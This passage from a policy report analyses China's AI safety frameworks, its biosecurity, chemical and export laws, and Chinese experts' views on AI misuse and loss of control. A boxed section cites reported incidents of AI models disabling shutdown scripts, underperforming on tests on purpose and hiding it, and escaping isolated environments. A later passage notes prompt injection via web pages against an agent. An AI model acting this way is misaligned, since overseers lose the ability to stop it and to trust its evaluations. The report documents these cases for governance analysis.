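The 2025 edition kept most of this wording but warned that sudden leaps in intelligence could not be ruled out. It also added a governance principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix on trustworthy AI. According to Sheehan and Singer, the appendix began with the need for people to keep the final decision, and the framework suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. In Jiang's article, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new focus on human control a "major leap".

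In its 2026 preface, TC260 states that AI has "already" shown signs of accelerating its own development, as models learn, optimise and improve themselves recursively. In recursive improvement, an AI system helps to build a better system, which then helps to build a better one still. TC260 calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this process might exceed what people can predict and control. Western researchers who worry about an "intelligence explosion" mean the same process. Among the Chinese statements that Wasil and Durgin collected in 2024, the warning about it came from university scientists. Two years later TC260, which works under the CAC, gave a milder version of that warning.

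The third edition also lists unexpected behaviour among the flaws of models themselves, next to hallucination. A boxed section cites industry reports of three kinds of incident:

- After users told some models to shut down, the models altered or disabled the shutdown script and went on working.
- Other models noticed that they were being tested, did worse on purpose and hid what they had done.
- In trying to raise their test scores, models broke out of isolated environments and into real systems outside.

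These reports cast doubt on the 2025 remedies. A one-click stop is of little use if the model can disable it, and a safety test is unreliable if the model can tell it is being tested. The drafters acknowledge that such behaviour poses new challenges for controlling and interrupting AI and for evaluating its safety.

The 2026 principle on loss of control repeats, almost word for word, Xi Jinping's April 2025 call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and his July 2026 statement that AI should always remain under human control. TC260's experts first warned about weapons in February 2024, but by September 2026 that warning still hadn't appeared in the published text of Xi's speeches. The omission may not reflect a lack of concern, since China already has officials who deal with weapons proliferation and the leadership may see no need for a new slogan. Even so, an ambitious official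 could gain more from work on human control than from work on biological misuse.

### Open models, closed models and export controls

Downloadable models are a difficult subject for Chinese regulators because Chinese companies are among the main suppliers. The 2024 edition addressed the subject indirectly, warning that flaws in a foundation model, a general model that other developers adapt, would spread to the products built on it. The warning didn't distinguish open models from closed ones.

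Sheehan and Singer describe the 2025 edition as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Its remedy, which Sheehan and Singer called "unsatisfying", was to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another. This addresses accidental defects but does nothing to stop a criminal from deliberately retraining a sound model. The acknowledgements listed Alibaba, which releases open models, and Huawei. Their involvement may help explain the mild remedy, though nobody has found a good technical answer to this problem.

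In the 2026 edition, TC260 is franker about open models and also criticises closed ones. It writes that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer can't update or repair every copy. The second problem is especially important for weapons. If a company discovers that its chatbot gives dangerous help with a pathogen, it can correct the version on its own servers that day, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

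TC260 objects that vendors alone design the safety mechanisms of closed models, and that the rules are opaque, hard for outsiders to audit and impossible for users to adjust. These criticisms are fair, and Western researchers make some of them too. They also suit China commercially, since the leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed. The Straits Times noted that Chinese developers promote open models partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify them for defence. Inspection helps defenders find flaws, but attackers can still remove the safeguards.

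TC260 uses the word anquan broadly enough to cover supply chains. It accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopoly and export controls to maliciously cut off the global AI supply chain, and it classes the resulting shortages of chips and software as an inherent AI safety risk. TC260 made the same complaint in the 2024 edition, but there it also told Chinese suppliers to obey export control requirements when they provide models abroad, so it doesn't object to export controls as such.

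This classification limits what readers can infer from a count of safety measures. A company that stockpiles chips has reduced an AI safety risk by TC260's definition, but stockpiling does nothing to stop a terrorist or keep a model under control.

### Innovation first, and a study of catastrophe

TC260 opens the principles of the 2026 edition by calling for equal emphasis on development and safety. It makes AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and risk prevention the starting point and goal. It then proposes to "actively study" consensus criteria for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

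The later edition calls for criteria on catastrophic risk, which the 2024 list did not include, and this change suggests that Beijing's concern has grown. The line about innovation doesn't show that Beijing has begun to care less about safety, because the 2024 edition already included an instruction to officials to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", beside the line about preventing risk.

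It is still a small commitment, because the sentence doesn't define a catastrophe, name an agency to do the work or set a deadline, and the criteria would bind nobody until adopted. An official deciding whether to delay or release a model could cite the sentence for either choice, since it gives development and safety equal weight and then ranks innovation first. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development in both its statements and its practice.

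A government could consistently want both fast innovation and strict limits on a few extreme dangers, as most countries do with aviation or nuclear power, but it would need to define those dangers closely enough for companies to know where the limits lie. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described a looser approach in an interview with China Daily. Wen said that there was no fixed balance between safety and innovation, and that the level of protection should follow the risks that emerge as innovation proceeds. This approach works well when early failures are small and give a warning, but badly for a weapon that might kill many people the first time somebody uses it.

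### A yardstick without penalties

None of the three frameworks is law. In its notice on the 2025 edition, the CAC called it a "technical document", as translated in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a Geopolitechs newsletter post on Chinese technology policy. A company that ignores a framework faces no penalty under it, but may be punished for the same conduct under the binding rules on chatbots.

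In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen told state television that the third edition wasn't compulsory, but that regulators could use it as a "ruler" to measure companies. He said companies that followed it voluntarily would earn more trust from their customers. The regulator that uses it may be the CAC, which reviews chatbots before their release, so companies have good reason to follow advice prepared under the CAC's guidance.

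That influence depends on someone taking the measurement. Li Yangchun, of a research academy that helped draft the third edition, told state television that "we" had built a system combining companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report on 央广网, however, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a CAC technical centre that also worked on the drafting, said that routine professional tests "urgently" needed to be put in place. These would check for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and measure the strength of safety guardrails.

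More than two years after TC260 first warned about requests for help with weapons, an official at one of the bodies behind the newest framework said that China still lacked regular professional testing of guardrails, the mechanisms that make a model refuse such requests. His remark is better evidence about enforcement than anything in the framework's text, because he had no obvious reason to make the system look weaker than it was, except perhaps to win money for his centre.

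### What has reached the standards

The frameworks can gain force when TC260 turns their ideas into standards. Sheehan and Singer think China is likely to do this far faster than the United States. In January 2025, four months after the framework's first edition, TC260 published a draft map of the standards needed to carry it out. By October 2025, standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect. Ten days after the second edition appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks.

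The committee has moved quickly on labelling but has made much less progress on weapons. The national standard most relevant to chatbots is the one on generative AI, in force since November 2025. Its first draft dropped TC260's earlier warning about biological and chemical weapons, so there is little reason to expect the final version to include a weapons test.

TC260 released emergency response guidelines on 22 September 2025, a week after the second framework had described terrorists using AI to build weapons. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that the guidelines cover three types of incident: harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. They set four levels of severity, and an example of the highest is AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Companies must prepare response teams, hold drills and report significant incidents to regulators.

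Apart from brief references to cyberattacks, the guidelines mention neither dangerous misuse nor loss of control. A company that caught a customer trying to make a toxin could perhaps report it as harmful content, since the guidelines list sharing hacking techniques as an example. But they don't direct the company to look for such a customer or specify how serious the incident would be. Concordia AI reasonably points out that the same teams and reporting channels could later handle more extreme dangers.

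TC260's work on agents comes closer to addressing loss of control. In spring 2026 it published a 90-page report, which the newsletter AI Safety in China summarises in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. Most of the threats are everyday failures, such as leaked data and the unauthorised use of tools. But the report also recommends limits on how independently an agent can act, and ways for people to intervene. If these become standards, Chinese companies will have specific instructions for keeping control of their agents. The newsletter's summary doesn't mention a test of whether agents would help with biological or chemical weapons.

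The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) began a separate project in July 2026, when one of its research centres invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark. According to Chen, its six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The centre plans to run automated stress tests and to try to "jailbreak" models (trick them into breaking their own rules). The jailbreak tests could include questions about pathogens, but the centre doesn't promise any in its announced plan. The plan covers 31 risks, the same number as the generative AI standard. This may be a coincidence, but if the centre has copied that list, the benchmark will mostly test what the CAC already asks about.

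None of these four documents is known to contain a CBRN test. The closest thing to official testing for these dangers is probably the benchmark run by CAICT, MIIT's think tank, which covers frontier risks but is not binding.

### Growing concern or expert drafting

Sheehan and Singer take the frameworks as evidence of growing concern. They say the second edition was written mainly for Chinese agencies and companies and proposed more detailed remedies than the first, which had already led to standards. They thought Beijing "may be giving real weight" to safety language that had been mostly symbolic. The third edition supports their view on loss of control, since TC260 now cites reported incidents and has a programme of standards for agents.

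Geopolitechs gives a more skeptical account of the same process, arguing that the government became much more cautious about AI after a burst of rule-making and that academic debate now has little influence on policy. The CAC has not hurried to issue new binding rules and instead maintains its influence through TC260's yearly updates. On this reading, the first framework was a "toolbox" that records what a broad group of experts and companies could agree on. An official can accept such a text without expecting to act on all of it, particularly when it covers nearly thirty risks and doesn't rank them.

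Other evidence suggests that Chinese institutions feel little urgency. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape human control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The broadcaster CNA wrote in its introduction to a September 2026 news analysis that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

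Geopolitechs shares the first reading's expectation that the frameworks will lead to more detailed rules. The two readings differ on whether a new passage in a framework is evidence of official concern or only of what the experts were discussing that year, and the record of the standards helps to settle this. Loss of control has moved from a closing speculation in 2024 to planned standards for agents in 2026, accompanied by Xi's own phrases, so the first reading fits the evidence better there. Weapons misuse appeared in the same 2024 list and has since been explained more fully, but it has no known test in the standards and no phrase from the top leadership, so Geopolitechs' reading fits better on weapons.

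## What binding law requires of AI developers, laboratories and chemical firms

China has no known law or regulation that requires AI developers to test whether a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or to hold back a model that fails such a test. Companies that offer chatbots to the public must test them before release, but mostly for banned content. The laws on biology and chemistry are stricter. They license laboratories, restrict materials and control exports. These controls might stop someone from carrying out a model's advice, but the laws place almost no duties on the model's developers.

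### The Biosecurity Law

The Biosecurity Law took effect on 15 April 2021, and lawmakers amended it in April 2024, according to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The amendment mainly moved responsibility for human genetic resources from the science ministry to the health authorities. The National People's Congress' official English translation, *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), predates the amendment.

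Article 61 bans everyone from developing, making, acquiring, storing or using biological weapons, and from helping others to obtain them "in any way". The law sets no fine for this, so prosecutors would use the Criminal Law, under which illegally making, trading or storing dangerous pathogens can carry the death penalty in the most serious cases. Ministries must publish lists of the organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that could be used to make such weapons, and work with "relevant military organs" to monitor the import, manufacture and transfer of these items.

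The National People's Congress put the whole system under the "central leading body for national security", which is the Party's Central National Security Commission, chaired by Xi. The ban therefore covers the army as well as terrorists, but any official who enforced it against a secret military programme would answer to the leaders who had approved the programme.

A prosecutor might argue that "in any way" covers a company whose chatbot gave a terrorist guidance, but would probably have to prove that the company knew what was happening. A company that never tested its model would know less, so the ban gives developers little reason to test for the danger.

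Laboratories have more specific duties. The National People's Congress divided biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk, and only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work. They must assess the risks, prepare an emergency plan, and either get official approval or file a record. Individuals may not set up pathogen laboratories. Provincial or national health or agriculture officials must approve any experiment on a highly dangerous pathogen, and the police oversee security at high-level laboratories.

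These risk classes are probably the easiest way to apply the Biosecurity Law to AI. A team that trains a model to design viruses is arguably doing biotechnology research, so ministries could put such work in the high-risk class and require approval before it starts. No ministry is known to have done this. A general chatbot that can answer detailed virology questions would be harder to fit into these classes.

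The fines give some idea of what lawmakers worried about:

| Conduct | Administrative penalty in the 2020 text |
|---|---|
| Biotechnology work that the state prohibits | 1 million to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times the illegal gains if these reach 1 million; a ban of ten years to life for those responsible |
| Foreign organisation collecting China's human genetic resources or sending them abroad | 1 million to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times the gains if these reach 1 million |
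| Collecting such resources without approval | 500,000 to 5 million yuan, or 5 to 10 times the gains if these exceed 1 million |
| Buying listed equipment or biological material without registering it | A warning and possibly 100,000 to 1 million yuan |
| Breaking national security rules for biotechnology research | A warning and possibly 20,000 to 200,000 yuan |
| Unapproved experiment on a highly dangerous pathogen | A warning and an order to stop and to destroy or hand over the pathogen; dismissal of those responsible if serious harm follows |

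Under this law, a laboratory that runs an unapproved experiment on a dangerous pathogen gets a warning, while one that collects Chinese DNA samples without approval must pay at least 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). Other regulations and the Criminal Law also apply to laboratory accidents, so China is stricter on pathogens than this comparison suggests. Still, lawmakers set the same maximum fine for a foreigner who takes genetic material as for forbidden biotechnology, which fits the broad Chinese meaning of biosecurity. Before giving foreigners information on China's human genetic resources, an institution must report to the government and submit a copy, but the law imposes no comparable duty on a company that lets foreigners download an AI biology model.

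### Orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can screen for misuse by comparing each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and checking who the customer is. No known national rule in China requires this. Some large suppliers, such as GenScript, do it voluntarily as members of an international industry group.

Article 39 of the Biosecurity Law may provide a basis for regulating synthetic DNA, although the law doesn't name it. Buyers of "important equipment and special biological factors" on official control lists must register their purchases so that officials can trace them, and individuals may not buy these items. Ministries could add certain DNA sequences, or the machines that print DNA, to the lists without a new law.

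That would help investigators find a buyer after an attack but wouldn't oblige the seller to check the sequence before shipping the DNA. A list of named pathogens would also miss a customer who ordered a dangerous sequence in short pieces from several suppliers. This is a serious gap because the DNA supplier may be the last company with a chance to refuse someone using AI to plan a biological attack.

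### Controlled chemicals and dual-use exports

China applies the Chemical Weapons Convention to its own companies through a 1995 regulation on controlled chemicals, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology enforces with its provincial counterparts. The regulation sorts chemicals into four classes, from those that can serve as weapons to common organic chemicals. A company may make chemicals in the most dangerous class only for research, medicine or protection, and only with the ministry's permission and in a small facility the ministry designates. A producer that breaks the regulation and ignores an order to correct the problem faces a fine of up to 200,000 yuan. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons also inspects chemical facilities in China, an outside check that biological facilities don't have.

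A newer law on hazardous chemicals has the stated aims of preventing accidents and protecting health, property and the environment. Xinhua's *China adopts hazardous chemicals safety law* (2025) reported that it would take effect on 1 May 2026 and cover production, storage, use, sale, transport and emergency response. Secure storage and sales records also make theft harder, and earlier regulations already required police permits for many purchases of highly toxic chemicals. The law is still poor evidence of concern about chemical weapons, since a country with a large chemical industry would need such a law anyway.

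Exports come under the Export Control Law of 2020 and a regulation on dual-use items that took effect in December 2024. The regulation replaced separate rules for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile goods. Exporters need a licence from the Ministry of Commerce for listed goods, technologies and services. They also need one for unlisted items if they know, or should know, that a buyer may use them for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. The fine for exporting without a licence can reach ten times the value of the deal.

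The rule on unlisted items is the most flexible of these controls because it depends on what the buyer intends, so officials don't have to foresee every dangerous product. But it applies only to exports, so it wouldn't cover a chatbot giving a user in Wuhan instructions for making a nerve agent. The police would have to rely on criminal law and the controls on the ingredients.

### Filing and testing for generative AI

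The main binding rules on chatbots are the interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023 (DigiChina, *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, 2023). A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or adjust the model, and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law. The CAC can inspect a service and demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms. Most penalties come from other laws, but the measures add warnings, orders to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspension.

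The details of the tests are in the generative AI standard that took effect in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* explains that regulators treat it as a requirement in practice, because companies must submit their keyword lists and test data when they register. Its 31 risks fall into five groups:

- violations of core socialist values
- discrimination
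- commercial misconduct
- infringement of people's rights
- risks specific to particular fields

A companion standard calls for at least 200 fine-tuning examples for each risk. Concordia AI confirmed that the final version did not restore the warning about biological and chemical weapons.

Even if the warning had returned, the required scores would be too low for requests about weapons. TC260's technical document of February 2024 required a model to give acceptable answers to 90% of a sample of questions and to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. A regulator might tolerate a few rude or politically awkward answers, but a model that answered one in twenty requests for help with a pathogen would offer little protection, because a user who was refused could reword the request and try again.

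A company could include weapons questions under the existing ban on content that promotes terrorism, and some may do so, but the standard is not known to require it. A model that refuses a question may still have the knowledge to answer it. To measure uplift, testers would have to compare how well people do relevant tasks with and without the model.

The measures also apply only to services offered to the public in China. In a 2025 article in *Science*, a group of Chinese legal and industry experts, including an employee of the developer DeepSeek, wrote that the system regulates providers of AI services and exempts scientific research and the open-sourcing of models, according to AI Safety in China. A laboratory could therefore train a biology model and post it for anyone to download without filing it with the CAC. The experts suggested more caution with the most advanced models because of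 "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models.

### Ethics reviews, emergencies and agents

The AI ethics rules of 2 April 2026, from MIIT and nine other bodies, require universities, research institutes and companies to have an ethics committee review each project before it begins. The CAC's filing system requires a review at a later stage. AI Safety in China notes that the draft ethics rules had required committees only "where conditions permit", a phrase that the final version dropped. Some high-risk projects need a further review by experts. Institutions may pay an outside centre to do either review, but the same centre may not do both for one project.

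These rules could keep a dangerous model from being built. Their weakness is that the developer appoints the committee or pays the centre that does the first check. China's general science ethics rules of 2023 list kinds of research that need expert review, including the synthesis of certain new species, highly autonomous systems that could endanger people's safety, and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. The list doesn't include models that could teach someone to make a weapon. CAICT and another standards institute plan to write detailed standards for the AI reviews, and a question about biological or chemical misuse would fit well in them.

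The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI but gives developers no new duties. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reasonably argues that the article still matters because it gives later rules a basis in national law. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* shows that the CAC, in its role as a Party office, helped draft the amendment. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for network operators that fail to stop banned information to 10 million yuan where the consequences are especially serious.

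The national emergency plan of February 2025, which lists AI safety, requires officials to prepare for an incident but creates no licensing or testing requirement for companies. Legislators amended the plan's legal basis, the Emergency Response Law, along with 14 other laws on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Officials responded much faster to AI agents, after a program called OpenClaw spread through China in early 2026. *AI Safety in China #26* describes a series of warnings and guides, none of them binding on developers. MIIT's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the program into leaking data, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a guide for users. TC260 then drafted a guide on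 how to install, use and remove the software safely.

The government issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026, but a company that ignored them would face punishment only if it also broke a binding rule.

### Enforcement so far

The CAC enforces content rules on a large scale. It reported that 302 generative AI services had completed their filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. In April 2025 it began a campaign against the misuse of AI. It reported in June that, in the first phase, officials had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items of illegal or harmful information and punished about 3,700 accounts. The targets included unregistered services and tools for faking people's faces and voices.

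No Chinese regulator is known to have fined a developer, or refused or suspended a model, because the model could help with a biological or chemical weapon. The CAC names the services that complete their filings but not those it rejects, so it might have blocked one for this reason without announcing it. If so, it would have had to use rules written for other purposes.

The few known biological cases mostly predate the Biosecurity Law. In 2018 the science ministry published six penalties it had imposed since 2015 on organisations, including the sequencing company BGI and a unit of AstraZeneca, for violations involving human genetic resources. In 2019 a court sentenced the gene-editing scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. These cases show that the state will punish prominent scientists and companies, but none involved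 a weapon.

The numbers aren't directly comparable, because banned posts and faked videos appear every day, while attempts to build biological weapons are extremely rare anywhere. Even a very worried government would probably have few weapons cases. Checks made in advance are more informative. The CAC has registered hundreds of services after reviewing how they handle political content, but no regulator has announced a required test for uplift.

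### The slow progress of an AI law

A general AI law could fill this gap, but progress on one has been slow. In its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, the State Council said it would submit a draft AI law to the legislature. The 2025 plan listed only "advancing legislative work" for AI's healthy development. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one of the expert drafts, denied that this was a retreat. According to Concordia AI, Zhang argued that the government was starting with small, targeted rules and changes to existing laws, with a comprehensive law to come later.

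The legislature's plan for 2026 lists AI legislation among its preparatory projects, which officials are to research and draft and the legislature will consider as circumstances allow. AI is not among the 15 bills planned for further review or the 19 planned for a first reading. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified AI law or that one would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

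The tone changed in July, when Jiang Yi, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, promised to speed up work on an AI law. The Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報 reported in *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* that he also called for stronger risk monitoring and a response to AI's effects on the economy and jobs. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, another official at the commission, repeated the promise and called for "basic, comprehensive" legislation, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin noted that China still had no dedicated national AI law. Three days later the legislature ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, though it had not yet passed a domestic AI law.

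The commission's focus on growth may affect what the law contains. Some legal scholars seem to have similar priorities. In an interview in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University wanted lawmakers to begin by removing barriers to AI development and settling questions about data, intellectual property and liability. They also wanted clear "safety red lines" but did not specify them.

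Several groups of scholars have written their own drafts, which have no legal force:

- The CASS group's *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* proposes a "negative list" of AI activities that need a licence, with registration for others. The group's outline for a fourth version adds duties to prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures.
- Zhang and Yang, in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a scholars' draft of 2024, set out when developers, providers and users are liable for the misuse of AI. In 2026 scholars at Zhang's university called for a legal framework that covers extreme risks, including misuse and loss of control.
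- A group at Nanjing University published a 13-page draft in April 2026 that bans the use of AI for terrorism and leaves most of the details to later regulations.

Caixin also covered a draft from Zhejiang University in October 2026.

The negative list is the most useful of these ideas for preventing the misuse of AI for weapons. If lawmakers put models with dangerous biological capabilities on it, developers would need permission before going ahead, and officials would have to decide what evidence to demand. The Nanjing ban targets people who use AI for terrorism. They are already breaking the law, and another offence is unlikely to deter them. None of the drafts is known to require testing whether a model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

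Open models could end up with lighter duties. Zhang and a colleague, He Jiaxin, proposed in 2025 that developers of non-profit open models might be exempt from algorithm registration if they published risk assessments, built in safeguards and fixed reported flaws. These conditions are demanding, but a published risk assessment would help limit biological and chemical weapons risks only if it covered them. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University wanted a permanent centre to assess the risks of open models. They think China currently lacks adequate ways to do this, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

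### Whether regulators need a new law

Defenders of the current system can reply that Chinese regulators don't need an AI law to stop a dangerous model. The CAC already decides which chatbots reach the public and could, as Ng pointed out, add questions about biological misuse to the registration process. It can also write rules quickly. Its generative AI measures took effect four months after it published a draft in April 2023. It published draft rules on AI companions in December 2025, and they took effect in July 2026, with a ban on virtual partners for minors. Companies often comply before any formal penalty. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* reports that some major platforms suspended their human-like role-play features while they reviewed new requirements.

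This argument works well for popular chatbots run by Chinese companies. A regulator with the power to block a product can get results with a phone call, and a test that a slow legislature wrote into law might be out of date within a year.

The argument is much weaker for models outside the filing system. The CAC's review doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally or publishes only for download. Departmental rules also carry small fines. Under State Council guidance from 2021, a ministry that creates a new fine without a basis in higher law may generally set it no higher than 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where a violation has harmed people's lives or health. A large AI company could treat that as a minor expense. Zhi and Dai proposed moving the rules on registration and security assessments into higher-level legislation to make them easier to enforce.

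Regulators have also had the necessary power over public chatbots since August 2023, and TC260 warned about AI help with biological and chemical weapons six months later. Adding a few dozen weapons questions to a bank of 2,000 would cost companies very little, so a fear of slowing the industry is unlikely to explain why regulators haven't announced such a requirement. Officials may not see the danger as urgent, or may doubt that they can write a good test. The CAC doesn't publish everything it asks during a review, so it may also be asking these questions already.

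## What Chinese experts argue about AI misuse and catastrophe

Chinese academics discuss AI-assisted biological attacks much more openly than Chinese leaders do. They disagree about how soon the danger will arrive, whether anything like the nuclear treaties could contain it, and how much American policy on it is meant to hold China back. Some advise the ministries that would have to require testing AI models for their ability to help make weapons, so their arguments may help explain why no regulator has announced such a test.

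### Six essays from Tsinghua

In March 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, six essays in Chinese on the misuse of AI by non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal gangs. The essays followed talks that CISS held in Munich that February with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss group that mediates in conflicts.

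Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, considers four routes to harm: cyberattacks, disinformation, CBRN weapons and autonomous machines. On weapons, Xiao argues that AI models reduce the training a person needs to attempt something dangerous, because they condense expert knowledge and pull scattered information together, though they don't give anyone a new weapon overnight. Xiao cites OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, in which a model without safeguards helped non-specialists understand complex chemistry faster than ordinary searching did. Xiao also cites a December 2025 report in which RAND, an American research institute, found that three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate technical guidance relevant to making a virus.

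Xiao concedes that the evidence is at an early stage and mostly describes possible routes, not attacks that anyone has carried out. All of it is foreign, and Xiao cites no Chinese test of whether a model helps with biological or chemical weapons. The essay is therefore good evidence that Chinese scholars follow Western research, but not that China has done its own.

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University argues that AI appeals to such groups because they can use open models that others paid to develop, while the country they attack suffers the damage. Investigators may struggle to trace an attack, so these groups have less reason to fear retaliation than a government would, and more reason to try things that governments avoid. Lu also worries that states might each respond to the threat by speeding up their own AI development and relaxing limits on it, which would start a race between large countries.

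Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, writes in an essay that terrorists' use of language models is still scattered and experimental. His main cases involve propaganda and radicalisation. Supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch used an AI-generated newsreader to publicise the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, and a young British man who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 had spent weeks talking to a chatbot "girlfriend" that encouraged him. Sun also argues that models make chemical and biological knowledge easier to acquire, but none of the essay's cases involves a chemical or biological agent.

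Qi Haotian of Peking University thinks the danger an AI model poses depends as much on circumstances as on the model's abilities. Qi argues that an AI tool for biological design becomes highly dangerous only where laboratory supervision is weak, materials cross borders easily and people share practical know-how online. If Qi is right, China's licensing of laboratories and pathogens already does much to prevent AI-assisted attacks, even though regulators didn't design it with AI in mind. By the same reasoning, China's lack of a national rule on screening DNA orders is more serious than its lack of an AI law.

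The essay on China's own practice is by Li Qiang, a scholar of military law at the China University of Political Science and Law who shares a name with the premier. Li describes a system involving regulators, companies, industry bodies and the public, and lists the Biosecurity Law among its legal foundations. But Li's examples don't concern biosecurity: Tencent vets apps more strictly, Weibo removes tutorials for banned AI products, and Douyin stages mock attacks to improve its model's detection of false information. Li also defines the subject very broadly, with harms that include attempts to split the country and possible culprits that include companies, universities and NGOs.

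The authors ask governments for quite different things:

| Author | Main request |
|---|---|
| Lu Chuanying | A binding convention with minimum standards for security reviews of open models |
| Xiao Qian | Restricted release for any model that tests show to have CBRN-related abilities |
| Sun Chenghao | Multilateral export controls on highly capable models and key equipment, and background checks on customers who rent computing power to train models |
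| Li Qiang | Risk testing, incident reporting and limits on deploying higher-risk models |
| Qi Haotian | Parallel American and Chinese safeguards, such as filters on biological and chemical answers |
| Zheng Lefeng | A list of red lines that China and the United States agree first and other countries then join |

Xiao's and Sun's proposals are the most significant, because Chinese companies would bear much of the burden. Xiao wants developers of open-weight models to test how non-specialists might misuse them, bring in outside biosecurity experts, and delay releasing weights when safety research isn't ready. Sun wants the state to require Chinese companies and institutes to keep supervising open models after release. Open models are one of China's main strengths in AI, so neither scholar is simply repeating a convenient official position.

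### Where the Tsinghua authors see a divide with the West

Xiao thinks experts around the world already agree on the main points: AI-driven disinformation and cyberattacks are near-term risks, CBRN misuse is less likely but would be extremely severe, and people must keep meaningful control. Xiao writes that they still disagree about whether to judge a risk by the intentions of the people involved or by its effects on the whole system.

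Xiao links this to a shift from "AI safety" to "AI security" in Britain and the United States, and translates the second term as 安全化, which also means turning an issue into a matter of national security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the Trump administration reshaped the American one. Xiao accepts that both governments had domestic reasons for the change, but thinks it slowed international cooperation because rivals find it harder to work together on issues they call matters of national security.

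The British institute's change of name matters less for biological weapons than Xiao suggests, because the institute kept chemical and biological misuse among its priorities. Xiao's complaint could also apply to Beijing, where the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security" and the security ministry writes about AI mainly as a weapon of hostile foreigners.

### Scientists who expect harm soon

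The best-known Chinese warnings come from computer scientists. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. In a speech at a Shanghai conference in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

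The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, dealt mainly with misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the participants' joint statement in Chinese and English. The participants expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow more slowly. They noted that in two years frontier models had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them on tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work, and that by mid-2025 models could help non-experts with some steps of that work.

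On biology the signatories made several specific requests:

- Developers of open-weight models should filter the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, which would slow its spread while researchers look for something better.
- Until other defences mature, only people whom someone has vetted should have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets.
- The leading AI countries should build their own capacity to measure uplift, for experts as well as for novices, and should get early access to risky models under a scheme like the biosafety levels of laboratories.
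- Governments should make the screening of DNA orders comprehensive and compulsory.

China is not known to require any of these by law. The list is therefore a useful standard for judging the government, and it comes from people whom the government honours. The statement also appears in Chinese on a Tsinghua website, which is evidence that the scientists do not save such warnings for foreigners. Still, a famous professor risks little by signing, and the statement does not bind Chinese laboratories.

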